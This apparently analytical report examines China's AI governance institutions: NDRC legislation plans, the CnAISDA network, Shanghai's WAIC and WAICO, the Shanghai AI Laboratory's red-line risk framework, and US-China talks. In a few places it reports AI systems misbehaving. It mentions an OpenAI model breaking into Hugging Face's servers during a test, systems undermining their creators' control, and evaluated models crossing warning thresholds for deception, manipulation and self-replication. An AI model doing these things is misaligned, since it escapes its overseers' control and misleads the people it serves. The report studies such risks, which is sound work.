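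By 3 November safety had become much more prominent. Wang Ruomeng, again speaking for the NDRC, announced that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Further laws would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The government would also create safety standards and ethical rules covering AI systems from development to everyday use.

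According to Phoenix's *中国给AI装上"安全阀"* (2026), developers and operators would have to manage risks more actively and disclose security risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. In return, companies would get transition periods, compliance guidance and regulatory sandboxes, which let them test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Officials would review the rules regularly, monitor AI's effects on jobs and support workers who lose out.

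Disclosure could matter a great deal if the government makes it compulsory. Life-cycle standards could also cover models that a company keeps for internal use, which the CAC's generative AI rules do not cover. That depends on details the NDRC has not published, such as which incidents count and who receives the reports.

According to Sina's *人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), the same official, Wang Ruomeng, also cited several AI safety incidents around the world that year and said that a Chinese model had helped deal with one international emergency. The NDRC wanted governments to develop safety standards together, warn each other of vulnerabilities and coordinate their responses. This goes further than the July plan, which had limited information-sharing to cyber threats. The incidents probably explain much of the change. Phoenix linked the announcement to OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models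 had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

There are good reasons not to treat the announcement as a turning point yet. The State Council first said it would work towards an AI law in 2023, and the justice minister, He Rong, promised in March 2026 to speed up research on AI legislation. Caixin noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI as of 4 November. Wang Ruomeng is a deputy department head, and the NDRC cannot pass laws, which is the national legislature's job. The announcement also came at a press conference that the NDRC had called to discuss new sources of economic growth.

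### Can a growth agency make safety rules stick?

The body that coordinates AI policy can influence which problems ministers discuss first and which compromises look reasonable. The NDRC has strong reasons to favour adoption. AI Plus sets a target for the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, but no comparable target for safety. Officials will therefore have to explain a missed adoption target, but may not have to answer for neglecting safety until an accident happens.

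The conflict is clearest with AI agents. TC260 is working on a mandatory standard for them while the government promotes their use. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer quoted in Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026), saw the government's May 2026 guidelines on agents as a basis for pilot projects that would help meet the 2027 adoption goals. If the objections to TC260's standard reached the NDRC, its officials would have to weigh an uncertain danger against a target barely a year away. It is not known whether the NDRC has ever weakened a safety rule to help meet an adoption target.

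The best argument for the NDRC as coordinator is that it has economic power, and companies and local governments can ignore strict rules from a regulator that lacks it. The NDRC influences funding, data centres and large projects, and has counterpart commissions in the provinces. It could refuse money or computing power to a developer that fails a safety test, which would hurt the developer more than a critical letter from a standards committee. Its support would also make it harder for industry to dismiss a rule as the work of censors who do not care about growth.

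A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on technology in the 15th Five-Year Plan makes a related argument, describing law in China as "critical infrastructure for innovation". The plan's chapter on new industries includes regulatory sandboxes and "trigger-based regulation". On this view, the planners want rules because companies and customers need to know what is allowed before they will invest. A serious accident could also set back adoption, so even an agency focused only on growth has some reason to prevent one.

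This reply shows that the NDRC could enforce safety rules, but there is little sign so far that it does. Neither the AI Plus document nor the July 2026 plan makes funding or computing power conditional on passing a safety test. The NDRC would also need people who can run such tests. It may be able to get them through CnAISDA, which Sheehan was told comes under the NDRC, but for now the evaluators work in other institutions.

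## Why did China answer foreign AI safety institutes with a network?

China has no national AI safety institute in the British or American sense, so the NDRC cannot send a worrying model to one for testing. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of eight existing institutions and does no testing of its own. Parts of the government reportedly competed to own it before it appeared in February 2025. This is the best-documented contest between Chinese agencies over an international AI role, though most of the documentation comes from interviews.

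### An invitation with conditions

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers set out plans for an international network of safety institutes in a statement that China did not join. The United States then began preparing to host the network's first meeting that November. According to Sheehan, China did not want to be left out, and foreign AI policy contacts told it that it would need its own institute even to be considered.

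Not every invited country had to meet that condition. In November 2024, Elmgren and Guest pointed out in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that Kenya and Australia had been invited without having an institute. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement either. China might therefore have set up an institute and still been refused. Elmgren and Guest thought a refusal would have embarrassed a government that had just copied a Western model to join a Western-led group.

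The network that met in San Francisco had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting as individuals. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists several explanations observers gave for China's absence, including bureaucratic friction, deliberate exclusion by the organisers and fear of being turned away, but does not establish which was right.

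China had a practical reason to care about the network of foreign AI safety institutes, because tests agreed there could become de facto regulations that China had no part in writing. Geopolitechs, whose author attended events around the Paris summit, reports that the Chinese delegation saw the network as an attempt to standardise model testing within the West.

### The experts who brought the idea home

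The idea of a Chinese institute surfaced publicly in June 2024, when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. In July the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin called for China to set one up. The same month, the decision adopted at a major Party meeting, the Third Plenum, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". It did not mention an institute, and the official explanation of the decision discussed jobs, privacy and international norms. But the passage on AI appeared alongside threats such as pandemics, and some people took it as encouragement.

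Three experts were especially useful as go-betweens. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xi Jinping has written him a public letter of praise. Xue Lan advises the State Council, MOST and the Foreign Ministry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. According to the centre's June 2026 report, it has held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019.

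These experts can endorse statements that an official probably could not. All three signed the "Shanghai Consensus" in July 2025, at the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao and Zhang founded with the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the signatories said that some existing systems already show the ability and propensity to undermine their creators' control. Participants in the fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, warned that unskilled groups outside government could have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

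It is harder to show that this reaches the leadership. Singer and colleagues suggest that the circle around CnAISDA may be influencing Xi's thinking, partly because a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". But the expert who briefed the session, former Xi'an Jiaotong University president Zheng Nanning, is not among the people they name as having built CnAISDA. At WAIC three months later, Zheng warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. So some of the same worries were reaching the leaders by another route, or had spread well beyond the original group.

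### Who wanted to own it?

Sheehan writes that the bureaucracy debated an institute through the late summer and autumn of 2024. He heard that parts of the bureaucracy were competing to own the new body, but he does not name them.

The rivalry between cities was easier to see. A Shanghai group whose name resembled a safety institute's launched in July 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September, under Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Beijing body abbreviated its name to "Beijing-AISI", using the usual English acronym for a safety institute, and hosted Britain's institute for a meeting that October. Elmgren and Guest thought both cities wanted national status for their groups. They suggested that officials might also be manoeuvring over a national institute's location, staff and goals.

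CAICT, MIIT's testing institute, also stood to gain, because a national system for evaluating AI models would have meant more work for it. Its June 2024 report called AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited fears of an AI takeover to explain why China needed such a system. CAICT's interest in the work does not mean its concern was insincere.

The published accounts of all this are less independent than their number suggests. Singer, Elmgren and Guest conducted dozens of interviews for their 2025 study and read hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They also wrote the later article in AI Frontiers, which draws mainly on that study, and Asia Society cites the study too. Sheehan, who works at the same think tank as Singer, commented on a draft. His report of a contest inside the government is consistent with what the other three heard, but it is not fully independent confirmation.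 No Chinese official has publicly described the contest.

### What China announced in Paris

CnAISDA debuted with eight members on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris summit. The middle column below lists each member's formal parent or main public backer, which is not necessarily the body that put it forward.

| Member | Parent or main backer | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Ministry of Education | Policy research and safety benchmarks; CnAISDA's postal address |
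| Peking University | Ministry of Education | Research on aligning AI with human values |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | The Academy, which answers to the State Council | AI ethics and safety |
| BAAI | MOST and the city of Beijing | Safety forums and model evaluation |
| CAICT | MIIT | Testing, standards and company safety pledges |
| CCID | MIIT | Industrial policy and support for trade associations |
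| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The city of Shanghai | Tests for severe risks |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | The city of Shanghai | Basic research; helped organise the Paris launch |

MIIT has two institutes in the network, while the CAC has none, even though it runs China's compulsory checks on chatbots. The CAC may have argued for a place and lost, or it may not have wanted one. Elmgren and Guest had already judged it poorly suited to dealing with foreigners because of its role in censorship.

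Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member because it had done little international work on AI. They suggest it may have been included to provide administrative help, since it already coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, or to represent industrial development among people mostly concerned with safety.

Neither of the new local institutes was included in CnAISDA, but Zeng was, through the Institute of Automation. CnAISDA's website lists him among its experts. It does not list Fu, although Fu introduced the organisation to foreign readers in a newspaper article and has acted as its main public voice.

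CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in talks with safety institutes abroad, but it also gives its members a joint platform for advising the government. As of October 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Several of CnAISDA's members test models, but under their own names. BAAI's main contribution to safety has been to bring Chinese and foreign experts together, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*.

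The text that CnAISDA circulated in Paris put the UN at the centre of AI governance, with safety institutes in a supporting role. It also called for scientific agreement on red lines and a way to stop dangerous models from spreading. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning about such systems. The English version is more demanding because a developer can be shown to have crossed a threshold.

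The organisation's Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name. It also uses the ordinary word for "network", which describes the arrangement better than the English "association".

### Is it part of the government?

Everyone involved says the government supports CnAISDA, but they have been vague about which part of the government. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance wrote in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) that CnAISDA's members set it up with the support of "the Chinese government". The institute's list of prominent guests at the launch includes the director of an MIIT laboratory and a vice president of CAICT, but nobody from the NDRC.

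Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that the relationship was ambiguous. They thought the NDRC might be the sponsor but could not confirm it. The next month, Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the NDRC, became the first official to publicly confirm government backing, according to Concordia AI. Huo referred to "the government" and did not say the NDRC was the organisation's sponsor.

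Sheehan's account, from mid-2026, is more definite. He writes that CnAISDA is not formally part of the government but that he and others were told it is "under the NDRC". The two accounts may both be right, since the tie could have become clearer in the year between them or remained unpublished. "Under" could mean anything from signing off on events to choosing the leaders. Unlike MIIT, the NDRC has no institute of its own among the members, so they might accept it as a neutral owner. That is a guess about motive, and no published document gives the NDRC authority over CnAISDA.

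### Stalemate, caution or display?

If several agencies wanted the institute and none could make the others give way, a network would be the likely result. Every serious contender except the CAC and the two new local bodies got a place in it, and none had to take orders from a rival. The timing also fits this explanation, because the government missed the San Francisco meeting that had made the question urgent. Geopolitechs suggested that the loose structure might simply reflect the lack of unified leadership on AI safety among Chinese institutions.

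This explanation has two problems. First, Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so the form alone does not prove a deadlock. Second, even if agencies settled on a network because they were exhausted, someone had thought of it well beforehand. In September 2024, while the bureaucracy was reportedly still arguing, Zeng showed a slide at the UN that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later took.

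China's leaders may instead have wanted to keep their options open. Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition let them avoid choosing one institution over the others and decide later who should test frontier models. Geopolitechs also raises the possibility that the government was undecided or preferred the existing arrangement. This reading is reasonable but hard to test, because the same network would have resulted whether leaders were unable to settle a dispute or chose not to.

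There is much better evidence that CnAISDA exists mainly to engage with foreigners. It launched in Paris, its website was only in English, and its organisers described it from the start as China's equivalent of a safety institute. It gained no power over Chinese companies. That purpose explains why CnAISDA does so little at home, but not why it has eight members, because one Tsinghua institute could have attended the same meetings.

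The most likely account combines these explanations. A body meant for dialogue abroad did not need a single agency in charge, so leaders had little reason to force a choice on agencies that disagreed. The agencies also gave up little by sharing an organisation without money or authority. The dispute would probably have been harder to settle if the winning agency had gained the power to block a model's release.

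Even a fierce contest would be weak evidence that the agencies disagreed about safety itself. Interviewees described competition over who would own the institute, but they did not describe one ministry wanting strict tests while another wanted none.

### What has it done since Paris?

CnAISDA's first big public event after its launch was a three-hour session at WAIC in July 2025, the conference's first main session on AI safety. Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened it. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Concordia AI considered the warning significant because CAICT helps write standards and advises officials. The updated company safety commitments were also released at the session.

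A year later, CnAISDA still had the same eight members. It held a smaller, closed-door evening meeting at WAIC for just over 70 people. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance reports in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) that members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India took part, along with science officials from embassies. Yao described new benchmarks and automated tests developed at Tsinghua, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role safety institutes should have.

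The network is a useful meeting place, but there is no record of a joint test with a foreign institute. Some of the reasons lie outside China. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI, one of the network's members, on a trade blacklist, which made cooperation with it legally awkward. China had also formed its network to join the group of foreign institutes just as the United States, the group's founder, was losing interest. The Trump administration cared less about AI safety than its predecessor, and that June it renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Asia Society, its officials have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety experts.

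There is also little sign that CnAISDA has changed how China regulates. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that contacts close to the regulators still understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information. Loss of control was getting more attention in some safety institutions. TC260's third framework addressed it two months later, but that document came from the CAC's side of the government, not from the network. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter on Chinese AI safety had headlines about the framework, talks with the United States and new export controls, but none about CnAISDA. Headlines are a crude measure, but these suggest that the activity was outside CnAISDA.

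Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety work abroad. So far WAICO has mostly focused on helping developing countries build and use AI, which leaves room for a separate channel between technical experts. A foreign institute that wants to compare test results still has to approach CnAISDA's members individually. CAICT, for example, has been inviting Chinese companies to register for its own 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

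## What does Shanghai gain, and how much does it shape national policy?

Shanghai has more at stake in China's AI diplomacy than any other local government. It backs two of CnAISDA's eight members, hosts WAIC every July, and will be home to WAICO. But national officials have signed and announced every commitment China has made through this work.

### What can a city do in foreign affairs?

China's central authorities control foreign policy. Under the constitution, the State Council concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, ratifies the important ones. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 lets provinces and province-level cities such as Shanghai run exchanges with other countries, but only within limits the central authorities set.

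Shanghai can invite foreign guests, pay for a conference, fund a laboratory and offer companies money or office space. It can also pass local regulations, as long as they do not contradict national law. It cannot sign a treaty or announce a position on China's behalf, and it has no authority over the ministries that can.

Shanghai's Party secretary, unlike most ministers, normally sits on the Politburo, so the city can put a request to the top leadership more easily than MIIT or MOST can. That access helps Shanghai win projects, but it does not give the city a formal role in deciding what China tells other governments.

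### How did a trade fair become a summit?

The first WAIC opened in September 2018. Shanghai used it largely to showcase its AI industry and attract more of it, and a city-owned exhibition company, Donghao Lansheng, runs the event. But the central government was involved from the start, with the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC among the co-hosts and Xi Jinping sending a letter of congratulation.

The conference became openly diplomatic in 2024, when the MFA joined the hosts and the event gained a second title, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Premier Li Qiang opened it on 4 July, and it issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. The declaration supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI and calls for a bigger say for developing countries, data protection, and measures to stop terrorists and criminals from using AI. Most of this follows the 2023 Global AI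 Governance Initiative. The declaration is a conference statement and binds no government. There is no public sign that city officials wrote any of it, despite its name.

Li Qiang returned in July 2025 and proposed WAICO. Cao (2025) reported in *Nation boosts global AI governance* that Li described global AI governance as fragmented and named hallucinations, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI among the risks. The conference adopted a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Concordia AI found the plan's safety proposals detailed but could not tell how anyone would carry them out.

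By 2026 WAIC was close to being a summit. Xi gave the opening speech, and the audience included the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, and 432 foreign speakers. The year before, guests had come from 73 countries and regions, according to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The 2026 total includes international organisations and the earlier one is for countries and regions, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to growth.

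The city gained prestige from this but lost some control over its own event, because a conference that Xi opens has to fit national policy, and organizers can't choose themes just to suit exhibitors as they could for a trade fair. MIIT and the NDRC both used the 2026 conference to publish their own international plans.

### Did Li Qiang's years in Shanghai matter?

Li Qiang was Shanghai's Party secretary from October 2017 to October 2022. WAIC began during his first year in the job, and the city opened the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2020. These ties are a reason to suspect that he was favouring the city when he later proposed a new international organisation and suggested basing it in Shanghai.

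The evidence for this is circumstantial. No published account of the decision shows Li arguing for Shanghai over another site. The official reason, which unnamed sources gave in Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), was that China wanted to use Shanghai's strength in AI. The city also had experience as a host, since the BRICS countries' New Development Bank opened its headquarters there in 2015, two years before Li arrived. Li had been governor of neighbouring Zhejiang when the Wuzhen conference began there in 2014, so loyalty to former posts would not predict which venue he would favour.

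Xi's involvement is better documented. Xi, who briefly ran Shanghai in 2007, visited an AI incubator there in April 2025 and told the city to aim for the lead in both developing and governing AI. The WAICO proposal came three months later. Xi presented it himself to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025, and announced the organisation's creation at WAIC the following July.

Li's time in Shanghai probably made him willing to sponsor the proposal and taught him what the city could deliver. But any premier would be an obvious person to announce it, and China would hardly have offered to host an intergovernmental organisation without Xi's approval.

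### Who set up WAICO?

The organisation took about a year to get from proposal to signature. National leaders and diplomats carried out each public step.

| Date | Step | Who acted for China |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2025 | Proposal at WAIC | Li Qiang |
| 1 November 2025 | Proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders | Xi Jinping |
| 16 July 2026 | Signing ceremony in Shanghai, 29 countries | Foreign Minister Wang Yi |
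| 17 July 2026 | Announcement at WAIC | Xi Jinping |
| 30–31 July 2026 | Eight more countries sign | The MFA |
| 6 November 2026 | Ratification | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress |

The MFA almost certainly led the negotiations, although China has not published a record of them. When Li made the proposal, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu explained it to the press. His explanation matches the account from Xinhua's unnamed sources nearly word for word, which suggests that the ministry controlled the message from the first day. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin received the representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam when they signed two weeks after the ceremony. Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed through their ambassadors, according to the Fudan centre's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

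Other agencies may have commented on drafts. The agreement touches on technical standards and industrial cooperation, which fall to MIIT and the NDRC, so China's usual practice would have been to consult them. How much they changed the text is unknown.

### What did the members agree to?

In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO's job is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

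The fullest English summary is SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit observers, which may be countries or intergovernmental organisations. Any state can apply to join. The organisation has three priorities:

- **Capacity-building:** training, joint research, exchanges on policy, and wider access to AI technology and services.
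- **Matching supply and demand:** linking countries that need AI with those that can provide it, supporting national "AI+" programmes and building open-source projects together.
- **Support for the UN:** helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals.

WAICO's general aims include reducing risk, but none of its three priorities is about safety. SESEC's summary does not mention model testing, incident reporting or limits on dangerous capabilities. A member could participate fully without changing how it regulates AI at home.

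It is less clear how technical standards fit into WAICO's work. In 2025 Xinhua's sources said that the organisation should help align countries' rules and standards and gradually produce international ones. SESEC does not list standards among its priorities, but RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising them first among its main functions, followed by making different countries' systems work together. The RCC is a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states. Six of its members signed the WAICO agreement, and they at least seem to expect the organisation to work on standards. SESEC points out that most WAICO members have limited technical capacity, and leaves open whether they will help write common standards or simply adopt Chinese ones.

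WAICO supports the UN, in line with the MFA's preference for UN forums, but Caixin Global notes that it operates outside the UN system. Its Council therefore does not answer to the General Assembly. Guterres did not publicly object to this. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

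Before the signing, Basu (2026) expected in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that China would use WAICO to build agreement among a smaller group and then coordinate the group's positions at the UN. If so, the two channels would reinforce each other. WAICO has not yet had a chance to act as a bloc, so this cannot yet be checked.

### Which countries joined?

Of the 37 members that SESEC listed in August, 16 were in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They included large developing countries such as Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The list did not include the United States, Japan, India or any EU country. Thailand was not on it either, although its prime minister spoke at WAIC.

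SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but China alone accounts for well over a third of that population.

Support for China's AI initiatives falls as the commitment they require grows. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building. The Group of Friends that China and Zambia lead at the UN on the same subject has about 80 members, including some UN bodies. WAICO had 38 members by November. Some governments that like China's message evidently do not want to join an organisation headquartered in China, at least not yet. Still, Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's proposed new institutions, and more than 30 of those countries did so within three months.

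### Who runs it, and who pays?

In August, WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. On 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still spoke of preparations to establish it. He said China would push to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Xinhua reports that he also said China was the first country to ratify, so no member ratified until nearly four months after the ceremony.

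Neither the ministry's account of the agreement nor SESEC's gives a budget or explains how members will share the costs. Most likely, China will pay most of the costs at first and Shanghai will provide the building and local support, as host cities usually do. Many other members have little money for a new organisation. Heavy Chinese funding would give Beijing influence over the Secretariat's work even if every country has an equal vote on the Council.

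Staffing matters for the same reason. A small secretariat of Chinese officials on loan from ministries would behave differently from one with staff from Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil. China has not said how it expects to fill the posts.

Xi made some firmer offers at WAIC, but they were promises from China, and there is no indication that WAICO will manage them. Caixin Global lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and a weather-warning system called Mazu for 30 countries. If WAICO's other members took all the training places, each would get an average of about 27 a year.

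Some members want specific benefits from WAICO. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed that his country host a regional office for Central Asia. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results such as better access to advanced models and computing power. WAICO has no computing power of its own, so the NDRC, Chinese companies or local governments would need to supply it.

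The Chinese officials closest to this work have also been changing. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) records that the legislature removed Li Lecheng as head of MIIT at the same session that ratified the agreement. Shanghai has a new Party secretary too, but nothing links either change to WAICO.

### The laboratory and its safety tests

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the city's strongest claim to influence over the substance of national policy. It builds open models and studies how dangerous advanced models might be. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. The laboratory also published a report that month applying the framework to leading Chinese and foreign models.

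The report covered seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception, self-replication, AI research that escapes control, and collusion between AI systems. For each, the researchers proposed a yellow line and a red line. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, while crossing the red line means the risk is intolerable and development or release should stop.

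No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, because they were good at changing people's opinions, and the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models also crossed it for deception or self-replication, but no model crossed it for cyberattacks. These results are more than a year old, and models have since become much more capable, especially at hacking, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

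The laboratory's red lines are far more specific than the Shanghai Declaration or WAICO's priorities. They give testers something to measure and set a point at which developers should stop. But the laboratory cannot make any company comply with them, and the national government has not adopted them as rules.

The laboratory's main route into national policy is its director, Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI security. As chair, he can bring the laboratory's methods into the drafting of national standards. But the CAC's standards committee decides what to adopt, and the city government has no say in those decisions. So if a red line from Shanghai ever appears in a national standard, it will be because the laboratory's scientists persuaded other experts.

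### The Fudan centre

Fudan University launched its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at the opening of WAIC 2025. The centre acknowledges strong support from both national and Shanghai authorities. In *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026), it describes what it produced in its first year, including:

- an index that ranks 40 economies on AI governance and gives weight to the concerns of developing countries;
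- a report on what governments had done since the 2025 Action Plan;
- a second version of Mirror, an AI system that helps ethics committees review research, now with an emphasis on medical AI;
- a new academic journal.

It is also a founding member of a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building, in which it represents China. Zhao Houlin, former head of the International Telecommunication Union, co-chairs its advisory board with the American academic Nicholas Dirks. These connections help China because foreign officials and scholars can deal with a university more easily than with a Party-state agency.

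Much of the centre's work explains and promotes national policy. It publishes English versions of Foreign Ministry notices and speeches, and uses the government's Action Plan as the starting point for assessing developments in AI governance worldwide. Its scholars may well also send ideas to the government, as would be normal for a Chinese university, but no published proposal from the centre can be traced into a diplomatic text.

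### Local rules and commercial motives

Shanghai passed one of China's first local AI laws in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. The law mainly promotes AI, but under it the city also keeps a list of high-risk products that must pass a compliance review. Other products mostly need disclosure beforehand and supervision afterwards. It also set up an ethics committee and allowed officials to waive penalties for minor violations, so that companies could experiment.

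The NDRC's plans for a national AI law contain similar ideas, such as testing products under relaxed rules. Shanghai's experience could influence that law, since Chinese leaders often let a city try out a policy before they extend it nationwide. But the resemblance is too general to credit to Shanghai, because Shenzhen passed a comparable law a few weeks before Shanghai did, and foreign regulators were already using risk tiers and sandboxes.

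Shanghai spends heavily to attract companies. In July 2025 it announced vouchers worth 1 billion yuan (about $140 million). Of this, 600 million yuan would help firms rent computing power, and the rest would reduce the cost of using models and buying training data.

Hosting international events serves the same purpose. A start-up that exhibits at WAIC can meet a foreign minister and a potential customer on the same day, and a permanent organisation could bring such visitors all year. WAICO's role in matching supply with demand looks especially valuable to local firms, because they would be close to the people doing the matching. The China–BRICS AI centre is already in Shanghai's Xuhui district.

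The city's choice of speaker also reflects these interests. At the Fudan centre's forum during WAIC 2026, Shanghai's representative was Pan Yan, a deputy head of its economy and informatisation commission, the local counterpart of MIIT. Pan promised to coordinate development with security and to create an open and fair environment for innovation. This is close to what a national industry official would say, and nothing in it suggests a separate Shanghai view on AI risk.

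### Wuzhen and Beijing as rivals

Like Shanghai, Wuzhen and Beijing want to host international discussions of technology. Wuzhen has the World Internet Conference, the CAC's own venue. Beijing has the ministries, Tsinghua University, many of the country's leading AI researchers and, since March 2026, the World Data Organization.

The Beijing body started up faster than WAICO. At its first general meeting, on 30 March, members adopted a charter and elected a council, which chose the organisation's leaders the same day, according to Kabar's *World Data Organization established in Beijing* (2026). It aims to promote the secure and lawful exchange and use of data. WAICO also covers access to AI technology, which requires data, so the two could easily end up running similar programmes.

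SESEC presents data governance in Beijing, the political capital, and AI cooperation in Shanghai, the commercial one, as a planned pair. That is plausible, but it is just as plausible that nobody planned the pairing and someone saw the pattern afterwards. The two cities compete for this kind of role, as they did over a national safety institute in 2024. Giving each city something lets the central government avoid disappointing either, much as it did with the members of CnAISDA.

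Shanghai got the institution with the highest legal standing, because governments belong to WAICO by treaty. But Shanghai has less freedom to direct it than the CAC has at Wuzhen, where the CAC can set the agenda largely by itself. Any important decision about WAICO will involve the MFA and, once the Council meets, dozens of foreign governments.

### Does Shanghai shape the content?

If Shanghai had much influence over China's positions, its priorities should appear in national documents, and some seem to. WAICO's agreement favours open source, industrial partnerships and practical applications, all of which would help the city's companies. But MIIT and the NDRC want the same things for the whole country, so it is unclear from the text who asked for them.

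The city probably has more influence over who meets whom. WAIC brings foreign safety researchers, Chinese companies and officials together each year, and the organisers decide how much room to give each subject. Shanghai has provided forums on catastrophic risk with a hall, visas for speakers and local officials who are comfortable with the subject. Some contacts between Chinese and foreign experts would have been harder to make without this support.

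On present evidence, Shanghai mainly provides the venue. The laboratory is the exception, and its influence comes from technical skill that the city funds but does not direct in detail. WAICO could give Shanghai more influence if its Secretariat hires heavily from local universities and companies. The effect would probably be small, judging by the New Development Bank, whose policies still come from its member governments after more than a decade in the city.

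## Who speaks for China in AI talks with the United States?

China has sent two different teams to discuss AI with American officials. In Geneva in May 2024, the Foreign Ministry department that manages relations with North America led the Chinese side. In New York in September 2026, Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations with Washington, led it. The change probably has more to do with whom the United States sent than with China's diplomats losing influence to its economic officials.

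### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva meeting was the first between the two governments devoted to AI. Sheehan lists the Chinese participants as the MFA, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The commission's presence was unusual because it is a Party body. According to Asia Society, a senior director from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side. Sheehan, working from memory, believes the Commerce Department also attended.

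Afterwards both governments called the talks constructive. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither government announced an agreement or a date for a second round.

A department responsible for the whole relationship with the United States will tend to raise wider grievances in AI talks. But having another department lead might not have changed this much, since the MFA's arms control officials make the same complaint at the UN about restrictions.

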